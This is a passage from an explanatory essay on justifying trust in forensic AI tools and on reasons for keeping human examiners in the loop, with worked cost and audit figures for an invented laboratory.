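These incentives are a good reason not to let the laboratory set λ alone. It could measure the hours and errors, and a panel that includes prosecutors, defence lawyers and representatives of victims could set separate values for avoiding false matches and missed matches. *Mathews* offers some support for leaving the choice to managers, since the Court gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who ran the benefits system. But those officials had to justify their procedure in court, and nobody can ask a laboratory to justify a value that it never publishes.

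### Is a defensible process enough?

Ferrario and colleagues conclude that Clarice's laboratory should maintain a "defensible and court-robust" practice rather than pursue the last small gain in accuracy. This view comes from computational reliabilism, a theory of when people are justified in accepting a computer's output. The theory builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if the person who holds the belief doesn't understand how the process works.

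In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations that nobody can fully inspect. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) compares such systems to a microscope. Scientists rely on a microscope because it works properly, they know how to use it, and other people confirm what they see. Durán and colleagues extend the theory to forensic AI and divide the evidence of reliability into technical, scientific and societal indicators. For Clarice's tool, these would include its error rate, its validation on suitable recordings, and the laboratory's peer-review system.

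Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as one technical indicator among many. A team can be reliable without it. If an AI system never made a mistake, an expert who always accepted its answers would be perfectly reliable, even though no team could outperform the system. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability. In their example, Jack, a mathematics student, corrects a free language model's mistakes while the model corrects some of his. The two do better together than either does alone, but nobody has properly tested the model for this work, so a classmate who copies Jack's homework has only modest grounds for trusting the answers.

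The case for putting safeguards first is strong, because they can prevent large failures. The invented laboratory spends 60 hours a year revalidating its tool after updates. Suppose that without this check, a faulty update would cause 100 extra errors once every ten years. Revalidation would then avoid an average of ten errors a year at six hours each, compared with 20 hours for each error avoided by reconciling disagreements. But this argument still depends on comparing errors avoided with hours spent. It supports spending time on safeguards first, and reconciling disagreements could also be worthwhile.

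A stable process can also be consistently wrong. The law review article *Accuracy in Adjudication* observes that courts could settle disputes quickly and clearly by tossing a coin, but the public would soon lose confidence in them. A procedure can make a decision easier to defend without making it more accurate. In the experiment with mock jurors, a second reading made the radiologist seem less at fault even though it missed the bleed. A laboratory therefore needs a minimum standard of accuracy as well as good procedures.

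Computational reliabilism also inherits the classic generality problem, which is that any single result belongs to several groups with different error rates. The invented laboratory's tool is right in 96% of all cases but only 58% of those where the examiner disagrees with it. It might do even worse on disagreements about shouted calls. The theory doesn't settle which figure a judge should use. The narrowest group fits the case best, but the laboratory may have too few test recordings to measure the tool's error rate for that group.

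More recently, the philosopher Alvarado (2026) has raised other objections, which Ferrario and colleagues summarise and answer. One is that a reliable process may not automatically justify a person in accepting its output. They reply that institutions should publish evidence of reliability that others can challenge. Alvarado also stresses a system's internal workings, which Ferrario and colleagues are willing to count as further evidence.

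Alvarado's remaining objection is that failures are hard to diagnose from outside a system. Ferrario and colleagues rely on monitoring and on clear rules for passing problems to someone more senior. But a forensic laboratory rarely learns the right answers, so monitoring there could miss a fault for years.

### Why keep a person when the AI system is more accurate?

If an AI system is more accurate alone than with an expert, adding the expert takes time and lowers accuracy. This was the case in four of the seven clinical studies described earlier. An institution may still want human review for accountability, to let people contest a result, or to catch new kinds of failure. The evidence for each of these benefits is limited, and none of them necessarily requires an expert to review every case.

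Accountability means that someone has to answer for a decision. An examiner can explain herself under oath, lose her certification or change how she works. There is some evidence that responsibility makes people careful. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted reports checked everything because they were legally responsible for the contents. But the experiments with mock jurors suggest that fear of blame could also push experts to agree with the AI system. An examiner who has five minutes to approve a likelihood ratio she can't check is only nominally accountable. An institution can assign responsibility without a full review of each case, for example by making a laboratory's director answer for the choice of tool and the rules for its use.

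Contestability means that people affected by a decision can challenge it. In New York, an outside defence expert found that a DNA program was leaving out data without making this obvious to users. This is a single example, but it shows that challenges can uncover faults that affect many cases. The expert needed access to the code, which an examiner's approval of each result would not have provided.

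A laboratory could therefore report the tool's results and offer a human comparison to anyone who asks. If defendants asked in 5% of the invented laboratory's 1,000 cases, its examiners would spend 250 hours a year on comparisons instead of 5,000. But most American defendants plead guilty, and many may never question the evidence. The offer would protect them only if they learned of it and received the examiner's result before they had to decide on a plea.

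A person may also notice failures that nobody anticipated. For example, a tool might give a confident score to a cloned voice that sounds wrong to an examiner. The best evidence that experts can help comes from the study in which two of them correctly judged the voices that an automatic system had got wrong. But the study used ordinary recordings, so it doesn't show how well experts detect a new kind of problem.

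Human work can also reveal an AI's fault by providing a comparison. When the breast screening AI in London flagged far too many scans, the human readers' much lower rates showed how far off its threshold was. A random sample of human readings could have shown the same thing.

Sampling works less well for rare failures. Suppose that examiners in the invented laboratory audit a random tenth of its 1,000 cases and recognise any failure they see. If a new problem affects 50 cases a year, they will almost certainly find it that year. If it affects only five, they have a 41% chance of finding it. Reviewing every case would catch all five, but at five hours per comparison it would take 4,500 hours more than the audit.
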